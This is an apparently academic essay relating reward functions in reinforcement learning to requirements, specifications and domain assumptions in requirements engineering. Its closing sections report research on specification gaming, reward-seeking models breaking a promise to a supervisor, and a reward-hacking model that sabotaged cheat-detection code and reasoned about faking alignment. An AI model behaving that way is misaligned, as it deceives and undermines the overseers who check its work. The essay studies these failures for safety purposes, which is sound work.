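Engineers can look for false assumptions before an accident reveals them. Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues write in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* that people naturally tend to imagine systems in which the software and its environment always behave as expected. Obstacle analysis counters this tendency. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, define an obstacle as an undesirable but possible condition that may prevent a goal from being achieved. For the handbrake, the procedure is as follows.

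1. Take a questionable assumption and negate it. "Engine speed is rising if and only if the accelerator is pressed" is false if the speed rises without the accelerator, or if someone presses the accelerator and the speed doesn't rise.
2. Use what is known about the domain to find conditions that would make the negation true. The air conditioner raises the engine speed, so it is enough for the air conditioner to start while the driver's foot is off the accelerator. If a condition is still too general to judge, look for its causes in turn.
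3. Ask people who know the domain how likely each condition is and how much harm it would do. Van Lamsweerde rates the air conditioner as critical, and very likely on hot summer days.
4. Change the assumption or the requirements. The brake could release only if the engine speed is rising and the air conditioner is not the cause. Or the designers could stop relying on engine speed and give the driver a button or a voice command.

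Each repair needs checking again. With a button, the designers no longer assume anything about air conditioners, but they now assume that drivers will press the button only when they want to leave. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend doing the analysis early, before anyone has fixed the boundary between the software and its environment, because more repairs are possible then. Engineers can weaken a goal, add a new one, or give a task to a different person or device so that the obstacle no longer arises.

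The weakest part of the procedure is the search for conditions, because it can use only the facts somebody supplies. Air conditioning seems unrelated to handbrakes, and an engineer who had left it out of the description would not have found the obstacle, however carefully they negated the assumption.

Automation can help check the deduction, but not whether the domain assumptions are true. In his slides *how to prevent disasters* (Jackson, 2010), Daniel Jackson (not Michael) demonstrates an automatic check on a door that has to cut the power when someone opens it. A program called Alloy searches for cases in which the assumptions and the specification hold but the requirement fails. It first found a case in which the power was on from the start, because the description omitted the initial state. It then found one in which a person touched the power source before the controller had switched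 it off. Daniel Jackson ruled out that case by adding an assumption that nobody touches the source within one time step of opening the door. Alloy then analysed 2,366 cases and found no further counterexample.

The check had shown only that the requirement follows *if* people are slow enough. Daniel Jackson warns that even when an analysis finds no flaws, a domain assumption or requirement may be wrong, or an interaction may be missing. The slides also include a recollection by someone whose family tested an early microwave oven at home. They used to defeat the door interlock and point the oven at a plate of eggs, which exploded. An interlock's designers have to assume that an open door gives an "open" signal, but users can deliberately make that assumption false.

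### Four places to look for the fault

A false domain assumption is only one possible explanation when a system does the wrong thing. In a slide on dependability, Michael Jackson (2004), in *Problem Structure and Dependable Architecture*, marks four places where the fault may lie:

- **Requirement:** the system satisfies R, but R is not what people wanted.
- **Domain assumptions:** the developers relied on properties that the world does not have.
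- **Specification:** S prescribes the wrong behaviour at the interface.
- **Machine:** the developers made an error in its internal design or construction.

The satisfaction argument gives an order in which to check the specification S, the domain assumptions D and the requirements R. The first check is whether the machine's behaviour satisfied S. If it did, the second is whether D and S together imply R. If they do, the specification was adequate for the world that the developers described, and the third check is whether D was actually true. If it was, then R must have been met, and any remaining complaint is about R.

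On this test, the late braking at Warsaw came from false domain assumptions. A different rule would have brought the brakes on earlier, but that rule is better only because the world differs from the developers' description of it. Changing the specification (S) can therefore be the best repair even if the fault was in the domain assumptions (D).

The handbrake case is less clear, because where the fault lies depends on which sentence counts as the requirement. If R is "release the brake when the engine speed rises", the car met R on the hot day, but R was not what people wanted. If R is "release the brake if and only if the driver wants to start", the same event shows that a domain assumption was false. An engineer can move the fault from the requirement to the domain assumptions by stating the requirement in terms of something further from the machine.

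## Whether a reward function is a requirement or a specification

The office robot that covers its lens is harder to diagnose than the handbrake because its designers wrote down a reward function but no requirement or specification.

A reward function is a formula, so by itself it is neither a wish nor a fact. It becomes part of a wish when the designers say they want to maximize the expected return. Some researchers treat that wish as a statement of the goal, which would make it a requirement (R). Others call the reward function a specification (S), as in the phrase "specification gaming". Neither reading fits the definitions well, for different reasons.

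### The reward hypothesis

The view that a reward function is a requirement rests on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field. If it is true, then for anything designers might want, there is some reward function r whose maximization amounts to getting it, and writing down r would be one way of writing down the requirement R.

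Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what the hypothesis assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes. An outcome is a history, meaning the sequence of observations and actions in a run, or a lottery that gives different histories with different probabilities. A reward function expresses the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preferences do. The reward at each step may depend only on the latest observation and action, which makes it a Markov reward, while the discount factor γ may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward function exists if and only if the preferences obey five axioms:

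- Completeness: of any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
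- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step. A shared first step can therefore weaken a preference but never reverse it.

Temporal γ-indifference is the new axiom, and the others come from expected utility theory. The others are enough to guarantee a reward function, since the designer can reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on the whole history of the run, and adding temporal γ-indifference makes a Markov reward possible.

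Sensible goals can break these axioms. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, which would rule out completeness. A designer who would not accept even a tiny chance of an injury in exchange for a cleaner office violates continuity.

Limits on averages can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example. In an invented, more concrete case, a robot should clean as many rooms as possible while breaking no more than one cup a night on average. Plan A cleans five rooms and breaks one cup. Plan B cleans nine rooms and breaks two cups. Plan C does nothing. The designer prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But a nightly coin toss between B and C averages four and a half rooms and one cup, which is within the limit, while a coin toss between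 A and C averages only two and a half rooms. The designer therefore prefers the lottery between B and C, despite preferring A to B.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues against the hypothesis more broadly. It proves that no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks with several objectives, certain risk-averse tasks, and certain "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

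Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate the axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues answer that these violations concern how people pursue their goals, not the goals themselves. That seems fair, but it doesn't address the limit on broken cups, which is a reasonable goal.

### A hygiene rule that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem for a known environment. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and writes a reward function for a learning agent, Bob. Alice may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths Bob might take. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of description includes tasks that no Markov reward function captures.

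One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that use each action in exactly one state. Suppose, for instance, that a robot cleans the kitchen, then the bathroom, and then stops. It has a red cloth and a blue cloth, and for hygiene it must use a different cloth in each room, but it doesn't matter which cloth it uses in which room. The state includes only the room the robot is in.

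The reward function has to assign four numbers: k_red and k_blue for using the red and blue cloths in the kitchen, and b_red and b_blue for using them in the bathroom, with any discount already included.

| Kitchen | Bathroom | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | k_red + b_blue |
| Blue | Red | Yes | k_blue + b_red |
| Red | Red | No | k_red + b_red |
| Blue | Blue | No | k_blue + b_blue |

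The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to k_red + k_blue + b_red + b_blue, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too, but the totals are equal. So no choice of the four numbers expresses the rule.

The rule violates the axiom of temporal γ-indifference, because the better cloth for the robot to use in the bathroom depends on which one it used in the kitchen. If the designer adds the kitchen cloth to the state, a reward of 1 for using the other cloth in the bathroom expresses the rule.

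Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly all the settings they tested. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether each set had a suitable reward function. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a finite environment or reports that none exists.

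These proofs don't refute the requirement reading, since designers can often enlarge the state. A stronger objection follows from Abel and colleagues' distinction between what the task is and which signal can convey it to the agent. They suggest treating reward as an answer to the second question. On their account, Alice has a task (R, in the terms of requirements engineering) before she makes a reward function r, and she may know far more about the task than Bob can perceive.

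### Rewards for states and rewards for signals

A requirement is a condition on the world, and Jackson notes that people can state it without mentioning the machine at all. So it matters what r takes as its input. Compare two reward functions for the office robot:

- r_floor = 1 if the floor is clean, and 0 otherwise.
- r_camera = 1 if the program detects no dirt in the image, and 0 otherwise.

Only r_floor could be part of a requirement. Nobody wants an image without dirt for its own sake.

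The theory of the reward hypothesis covers both cases. Bowling and colleagues first consider subjective goals, for which the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. A subjective goal for the office robot is a preference about camera images and actions. They then extend the theorem to objective goals, which belong to a designer with a separate stream of observations. The designer may see more than the agent, for instance by walking round the office. But the designer's preferences still compare streams of observations, and a designer can overlook a dirty corner.

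The number the agent receives as reward is itself an observation. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* quotes David Silver and colleagues, well-known supporters of reward as a basis for intelligence, who define a reward as "a special scalar observation".

In a simulator, a program can look up whether the simulated floor is clean, so the designers can implement r_floor itself. Theoretical work usually treats reward this way too. Abel and colleagues, for example, let r depend directly on the state. But to reward a robot for cleaning a real floor, the designers again need a signal and an assumption that the signal is accurate.

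A defender of the requirement reading can reply that the requirement is the *true* reward rather than the proxy reward, and that designers may state the true reward over the whole history of the world without planning to compute it. This is a good reply, because requirements don't have to be computable by the machine and the definitions don't forbid stating them with numbers. But a defender who makes it concedes that r_camera, the function in the training code, is not the requirement.

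### Graded rewards and yes-or-no requirements

Even a true reward differs in form from the requirements described in the 1990s, which are either met or not met. The turnstile requirement, for example, is violated if more visitors enter than have paid. A return has no such threshold and can only be higher or lower.

Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, forcefully defends the yes-or-no form. A requirement should let the customer tell, by observing the environment, whether the system has met or violated it. "Goods shall be ordered as soon as possible" fails this test because no delay, however long, would violate it. An engineer who read it as "within two days" would be making a business decision that belongs to the customer. Even "within two days in 60% of cases" is too vague without a period, such as each month. Chopra accepts that customers have preferences and optional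 wishes, but thinks these belong to an earlier stage, when customer and engineer choose which set of requirements to build for. Once they have chosen, every requirement in the set is binding.

Like "as soon as possible", "make the expected return as high as possible" can't be checked by watching one robot, even for a year, because that wouldn't show whether a better policy exists. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* makes the same point about specifications. An engineer can check whether a single specification satisfies the requirements, but has to compare it with others to check whether it is the best.

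Other requirements engineers have moved towards grading. *A core ontology for requirements* criticises Zave and Jackson's scheme for leaving out some of what customers communicate, including their evaluations. In *The Logic of Requirements*, Mylopoulos summarises a proposal he developed with Ivan Jureta and Stéphane Faulkner in 2008. Besides domain assumptions, it has goals ("meeting scheduled"), qualities ("within one day") and preferences ("mornings if possible"). A specification solves the problem if it achieves the goals and qualities, and no other specification that does so satisfies more of the preferences. Mylopoulos calls this "an optimal planning problem", which sounds much like reinforcement learning.

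In that proposal, preferences only help to choose among specifications that already achieve every goal, but a scalar reward puts goals and preferences on one scale. Scheduling enough meetings in the morning could therefore make up for failing to schedule another meeting at all. Designers can make the penalty for a missed goal very large, but under the continuity axiom, finite rewards cannot give the goal absolute priority.

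Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, grade requirements by measuring something in the world. Their example is the London Ambulance Service. The goal is for an ambulance to reach every urgent incident within 14 minutes of the first call. No service manages this every time, so they define a response time for each incident and two quantities to maximize:

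| Quantity | Current value | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents reached within 8 minutes | 35% | 50% |
| Share of incidents reached within 14 minutes | 80% | 95% |

They warn that a wrongly chosen quantity can lead to wrong decisions, and mention the average response time as an alternative. In an invented example, dispatching method X reaches 96 of 100 incidents in 13 minutes and the other four in an hour, while method Y reaches 90 in 8 minutes and ten in 20 minutes. X reaches more incidents within 14 minutes (96% against 90%), but Y has the shorter average response time (9.2 minutes against 14.9). A reward of 1 for each arrival within 14 minutes would favour X, and a penalty for each minute of waiting would favour Y. Neither reward function involves a measurement error, so choosing between them requires deciding what the service is for.

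Letier and van Lamsweerde object to grades that have no physical meaning. If an engineer scores "fast intervention" at 0.7, or gives two goals weights of 3 and 5, nobody can check the numbers, even after the system is running. The objection applies to many rewards for language models. When a grader's criterion has a weight of 0.6, for example, it is hard to say what fact about the world would make that weight wrong.

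A yes-or-no requirement R can be expressed as a reward of 1 at the end of a run in which the system met R, and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected return equal to the probability of meeting R. A threshold can also turn a graded quantity into a yes-or-no requirement, as the ambulance targets do. Grading alone is therefore no reason to reject the view that a reward function is a requirement. But a reward function contains no threshold, and training may continue to optimize for a higher return long after any customer would have been satisfied.

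A graded reward also doesn't show that the underlying wish is graded. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) takes formulas that are usually either true or false and computes how far each one is satisfied on a scale from 0 to 1. For "eventually p", the score is the highest value that p has reached, and for "always p" it is the lowest. The purpose is to avoid rewards that occur very rarely, such as a reward for winning NetHack. The graded rewards produced better results than yes-or-no rewards in environments where partial progress was measurable. The grading here serves the training, and the designers may not care about partial success at all.

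### What machine learning researchers call a specification

The specification reading is more common in AI safety, but the field uses the word in several senses. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls it a specification problem when an agent's reward differs from a hidden function that measures its real performance. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for reward hacking. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the robot turned the red block upside down instead. *Specification gaming* uses "task specification" to mean the reward function together with any auxiliary rewards and the training environment. DeepMind (2022) likewise describes systems that learn the wrong goal despite training with a "correct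 specification".

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) explain a widely used three-level scheme with the example of a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification describes what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to a certain place in a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is the objective that the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. In *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Alexander (2018) credits DeepMind's safety blog with the terms "ideal" and "revealed", and adds that a gap between the two is not unique to machine learning, or even to software.

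*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses "specification" differently again. It proposes systems with a "safety specification", which mathematically describes acceptable effects, and a separate "world model", which describes how the AI system affects the world. A verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI system satisfies the specification.

| Term | What it covers | Nearest term in requirements engineering |
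|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification (Rudner and Toner) | What the designer wants | Requirement, R |
| Safety specification (*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*) | Acceptable effects on the world | Requirement, R |
| Design specification (Rudner and Toner) | The objective built into the system | Disputed |
| Task specification (Krakovna and colleagues) | Rewards and training environment | A mixture |
| Revealed specification (Rudner and Toner) | What the system does | None, since it is a fact about the machine and not a wish |

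In ordinary English, any precise statement of a task can be called a specification. The drawback of dividing specifications into ideal, design and revealed levels is that it leaves no separate place for domain assumptions. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, and say that its designers had misspecified the task by making incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. Requirements engineers would count those assumptions as errors in the domain assumptions (D), and then ask separately whether anything was wrong with the specification (S).

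That leaves the design specification, the r in the training code, as the only real candidate for S. It fits well with the condition that a specification mention only shared phenomena, since the office robot's reward function refers only to the camera image.

Many reward functions use signals, such as a simulator's record of a block's height or the clicks of human judges, that reach the computer doing the training but never the finished machine. Such a reward function is a statement about the machine's interface only if "the machine" includes the training equipment.

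### One reward function, two best policies

Jackson's other condition is meant to let a programmer build the machine from the specification alone, without knowing the environment. A small grid world shows why r doesn't contain enough information for that.

A delivery robot has to reach its charger on this floor:

| Square A | Square B | Square C |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | **Tile** | **Charger** |
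| Wall | Stairwell | Wall |

The robot moves one square at a time. Its reward function, without discounting, is:

- −1 for each move;
- a further +10 if the docking contact closes, which ends the run;
- a further −10 if the tilt switch shows a fall, which also ends the run.

The short route goes straight across the tile and takes two moves. The long route goes up and round through squares A, B and C, and takes four. The tile may be slippery. Whenever the robot tries to leave it, there is a probability p that the robot slides into the stairwell instead. Everything else works reliably. The expected returns are:

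Short route: −2 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 8 − 20p

Long route: −4 + 10 = 6

The short route has a value of 8 and the long route 6 in a building where the tile is dry (p = 0), so the short route is better. If the tile is wet in another building and p = 0.2, the short route's value is only 4 and the long route is better. The best policy changes at p = 0.1, although r is the same in both buildings.

This r satisfies the condition about shared phenomena, since it refers only to move commands, a contact and a switch. But a programmer who has only r can't tell whether the robot should leave the start square by going right or up. The programmer also has to know that the tile is slippery, which is a fact about the building and so belongs in D. By contrast, "go up, right twice, then down" is a specification that a programmer could implement without knowing about the tile.

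Abel and colleagues prove a companion result that holds the task constant instead of the reward. For some tasks, a suitable reward function exists in each of two environments, but no single reward function works in both. They conclude that the designer must know exactly which environment the agent will act in.

Their experiments include a policy that makes sense only under particular dynamics. In a standard grid world with a fire, each move has a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The policies they chose as acceptable are so cautious that the agent never tries to move past the fire when next to it. Instead, it picks a safe direction at right angles to its route and relies on a slip to carry it forward. Without slips, an agent with the same policy would make no progress there.

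A defender of the specification reading can answer that the machine is the *learner*, not the policy. A programmer who knows nothing about tiles can write a standard learning algorithm and install it in either building, where it will find the better route. On this view, r and the instruction to maximize expected return specify one machine that suits both buildings.

This is the best reply available, and it describes fairly well what developers do, but whether the learner succeeds still depends on the building. The robot has to cross the tile many times to estimate p, and it will sometimes fall down the stairs. If it breaks in its first fall, it learns nothing more. The instruction also has the wrong form. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* quotes Zave and Jackson's rule that specifications "do not refer to the future", but the expected return is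 a sum of future rewards. Jackson's instructions depend only on past signals. A policy can have that form, but a reward function doesn't tell the machine to do anything.

### Reward machines and temporal logic

Some researchers derive rewards from formal specifications, and their work is the strongest support for treating a reward function as a specification. Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Reward Machines*, give the example of an office robot that must fetch coffee and mail, in either order, and take them to the office without stepping on any decorations. This task is hard to express with a Markov reward because the value of arriving at the office depends on what the robot collected earlier.

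A reward machine solves the problem by keeping track of the stage that the task has reached. It is an automaton, a simple device with a fixed set of internal states, and it moves between them when certain events occur:

1. It starts in a state in which the robot has collected nothing.
2. If the robot gets coffee, it moves to a "coffee" state, and if the robot gets mail, to a "mail" state.
3. When the robot gets the missing item, it moves to a "both" state.
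4. If the robot then reaches the office, it pays a reward of 1 and stops.
5. If the robot steps on a decoration before that, it pays −∞ and stops.

Every other transition gives a reward of 0. The agent learns from the combination of its position and the automaton's state, so an ordinary learning algorithm works. The same method works for the two cloths, with one state for "red in the kitchen" and another for "blue in the kitchen".

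Designers don't have to draw the automaton by hand. They can write the task in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. With d for stepping on a decoration, c for coffee, m for mail and o for being at the office, the core of the task is:

G ¬d ∧ [ F(c ∧ F(m ∧ F o)) ∨ F(m ∧ F(c ∧ F o)) ]

Software can translate such a formula into a reward machine, but in the worst case the machine's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Alechina and Logan also list a 2026 method by Varricchione and colleagues that starts from an abstract model of the environment. A program searches the model for a strategy that achieves the task, then converts the strategy into a reward machine. This method therefore requires assumptions about the environment before there is any reward function.

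The approach has a guarantee that ordinary reward functions lack. According to Alechina and Logan, any optimal policy for such a reward machine satisfies the formula, if the formula can be satisfied. Whether it can be depends on the office. Suppose every route to the coffee passes a decoration that the robot has a one in a thousand chance of hitting. Every attempt then has an expected return of −∞, while standing still earns 0, so the best policy is to stand still. Nobody can tell this from the formula or the automaton without also knowing the floor plan and how reliably the robot moves.

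It is also doubtful that the formula is a specification in Jackson's sense. It refers to coffee, mail and decorations, which are things in the office, so it reads more like a requirement. A labelling function links these things to the machine. It takes the current state, the action and the next state, and returns the events that have just occurred. Adalat and Belardinelli's method relies on a similar function. In a grid world, a program can read the events directly from the simulator. In a real office, someone has to build a coffee detector, and the reward machine will give a reward whenever the detector signals coffee, even if there is none.

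## The reward function as a criterion for finding the program

A reward function r can be read as a requirement, as a specification, or as part of the process that produces the program. On the third reading, r describes neither the world nor the finished machine. The coffee robot, for example, needs its rewards only during training. Once it works in an office, the developers can stop computing rewards and the robot will still fetch coffee, because it runs only the policy. A finished language model likewise answers questions without anyone scoring the answers.

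Dog breeding works in a similar way. A breeder whose customers want dogs that herd sheep may keep the fastest puppies from each litter. "Keep the fastest" is a rule for choosing puppies. It isn't what the customers asked for, and it doesn't describe any particular dog, but it is a good rule if it leads to dogs that herd well.

### The reward design problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto drew this distinction in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), which uses two functions where most of the field uses one. The designer has a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history, while the agent learns from a separate reward function. The best reward function is the one whose agent achieves the highest average fitness in the environments that matter to the designer, and it doesn't have to resemble the fitness function.

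In one of their simulations, the agent's fitness goes up only when it eats. Food comes in boxes, but the boxes are empty for the first half of the agent's life. An agent that earns reward only for eating would get no feedback during that time, much like a NetHack player that earns reward only for winning. The reward functions that led to the most eating also rewarded opening boxes, so the agent had already learned to open them when the food arrived. Someone who read such an r as a requirement would wrongly conclude that the designer wants boxes opened for their own sake.

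Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, build on this work to define the reward design problem. The designer starts with an instruction I, such as a sentence describing the task, an environment E and a learning algorithm L, which takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. A score function measures how well the policy's behaviour matches the instruction. The problem is to find the r that maximizes

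score(L(E, r), I)

The instruction is the closest thing here to a requirement (R), and the score function measures how well the system meets it. The reward function is only something the designer may vary. L takes E as well as r, so the same reward function can lead to different behavior, as it did when the delivery robot took different routes in a dry building and a wet one.

Different reward functions can also lead to the same policy. Suppose the delivery robot gets an extra 3 points whenever it enters square A and loses 3 whenever it leaves. The long route passes through A once, so its return is still 6, and the short route never touches A. The new function ranks the routes as before, even though it seems to put a value on being in square A. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), and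 designers use such additions to speed up learning.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots. In one task, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it gently to a target. An earlier program, Eureka, uses a language model to write the reward function as code and revise it using training statistics. Eureka found rewards under which the humanoid threw the package to the target, which the benchmark counts as a success. Lee and colleagues added a model that analyzes videos of the trained robot, identifies faults such as throwing, and revises the code to correct them. For the humanoid tasks, each run produced eight candidate reward functions in each of five rounds, for a total of 40 from the same unchanged instruction.

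Separating the score from the reward only moves the accuracy assumption from r to the score function. In the final evaluation, GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each policy from 1 to 5. Anyone who relies on those ratings assumes that a robot that looks obedient on video is obedient. The simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the object shows how that assumption can fail.

The reward design problem also involves assumptions that the reference model of 2000 lacks. In that model, the programmer has to show that the program, running on its platform, satisfies the specification (S). Developers who train a policy have no such proof. They infer from the policy's high score under r in the training environments that it will probably do what they want. That inference depends on assumptions about the learning algorithm, the starting network and the choice of training environments. Developers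 rely on these assumptions to obtain a program, whereas the domain assumptions (D) in the original model are used to get from the specification to the requirement.

### Reward as evidence of what the designer wants

If designers choose r because it works in the environments they have in mind, r is a clue to their wishes, and nobody should take it literally anywhere else. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues turned this thought into a method in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their robot treats the reward function it receives as an observation about a hidden true reward, r_true. The method assumes that a designer with that true reward would have picked r with a probability proportional to

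exp(β × the true return of the behaviour that r produces in E)

Here E is the training environment and β measures how well the designer chooses. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible r_true.

In the paper's main example, the designers think of a landscape with paths and grass, and the robot later comes across lava. The following numbers are invented. Crossing the lava saves 2 points of travel time, and before seeing r, the robot assigns equal probability to lava being harmless and to lava carrying a 100-point penalty. A robot that takes r literally finds no penalty for lava and crosses. A robot using the method reasons that E contained no lava, so the designers would have been equally likely to write this r whether or not lava was harmful. Both probabilities therefore stay at one half, crossing is worth 2 − 50 = −48 points on average, and the robot goes around. Hadfield-Menell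 and colleagues make the robot more cautious still by having it plan for bad cases among the plausible true rewards.

The method assumes that designers keep a reward function only if it produces behaviour they want in E. In van Lamsweerde's terms, this assumption about people is an expectation, which the robot can't enforce. Suppose there had been a little lava in a corner of the training map, and the designers never noticed the robot crossing it. The robot would take the missing penalty as strong evidence that lava is harmless. The robot also has to know which environment the designers had in mind, and its list of possible true rewards has to include one that mentions lava. So the method replaces the assumption that r is right everywhere with the weaker assumption that it was right in the situations the designers checked.

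Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, try to learn the true reward without running anything in the environment. They have a language model propose measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. A judge then chooses between imagined outcomes, such as fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown or more cases under looser rules, and the method finds feature weights that fit these choices. This comes close to treating r as a requirement again, because the judge compares states of the world without asking how a policy might bring them about. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still call the result an approximation of a true reward that nobody can observe. One version of the method also depends on a standard model of how people's choices reflect differences in value,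 which they admit can be limiting.

Inferring wishes from a reward function is also difficult because reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to reach them, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The reward for opening boxes, for example, helps only because food will later turn up in boxes. It encodes a fact about the world in r, where that fact looks just like a wish. If the food appeared under stones instead, the designer's goal would be the same but the reward would be wrong.

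### Whether reward becomes the system's aim

So far we have treated r as a tool for the designer. But if training reliably produced systems that try to get as much reward as possible, r would also describe the finished machine, or at least its goal.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about training neural-network policies, Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained system will pursue reward. When a reward arrives, the training procedure strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. For example, someone might press a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network was presumably processing rubbish, bins and arm movements as it did so, so training strengthens those computations. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so training has never strengthened button-pressing. It might even come to know that the button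 produces reward without being moved to press it, just as a person can know that a drug is pleasurable and not want to take it. Turner left open the possibility that a system could come to pursue reward, but argued that this would need its own explanation.

There is good evidence for the first half of the argument, that the result depends on what the system was already doing. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a simple table of action probabilities. Reward depended on each action's hidden quality, and the actions also had a trait that the reward function ignored. The trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and rarer when it was correlated with low quality, although the reward function was identical in every run. It could not spread if none of the available actions had it. The researchers track these changes with the Price equation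 from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to its covariance with success. Similarly, a breeder who selects for speed may get nervous dogs if the faster dogs tend to be more nervous.

The starting point matters in large models too, so predicting the effects of training requires both r and the starting model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used measurements of a language model before reinforcement learning to predict how much each part of its reward would improve. With one constant fitted on a single run, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Measurements from the start of training also predicted whether a given bad habit would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

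The second half of Turner's argument, about the robot that is not moved to press its button, has held up less well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to care about the grader, the automated process that scores their work. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Good behaviour can't show whether a model is reward-seeking, because a model trying to please the grader behaves like one trying to do the task whenever the grader rewards the task.

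The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of these documents. Some copies read about a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that wants honesty. Others read the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was given a programming task that tempted it to break the promise.

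| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law, while their choices in conflicts among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

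*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. One possible explanation is the variety of the training. Højmark and colleagues point out that guessing what the grader will reward helps on almost every task, while a habit suited to one kind of task helps only there. In a toy mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it is very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Nobody has yet shown that diversity explains the difference between o3 and Olmo.

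Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, goes further in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). According to the summary that introduces his lectures, he holds that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. The o3 results support part of this claim. But Turner was right to ask for an explanation, because the early version responded only weakly to the grader's supposed wishes and Olmo showed no such effect.

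Even the late version of o3 did not contain its reward function. The documents about the grader were false, and the two groups of copies came from the same training run with the same rewards, yet they behaved very differently. The model was acting on its beliefs about what would earn reward, and someone could change those beliefs without changing r. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that would do about equally well in training. So an engineer who knows r, and knows that a model is good at earning reward, still doesn't know what motivates the model.

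### The same reward with and without permission

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much the result of training can depend on something outside the reward function. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's programming environments that they knew to be exploitable. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that means success. The model learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned.

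They then repeated the training with a line in the instructions changed to present cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75–90% lower.

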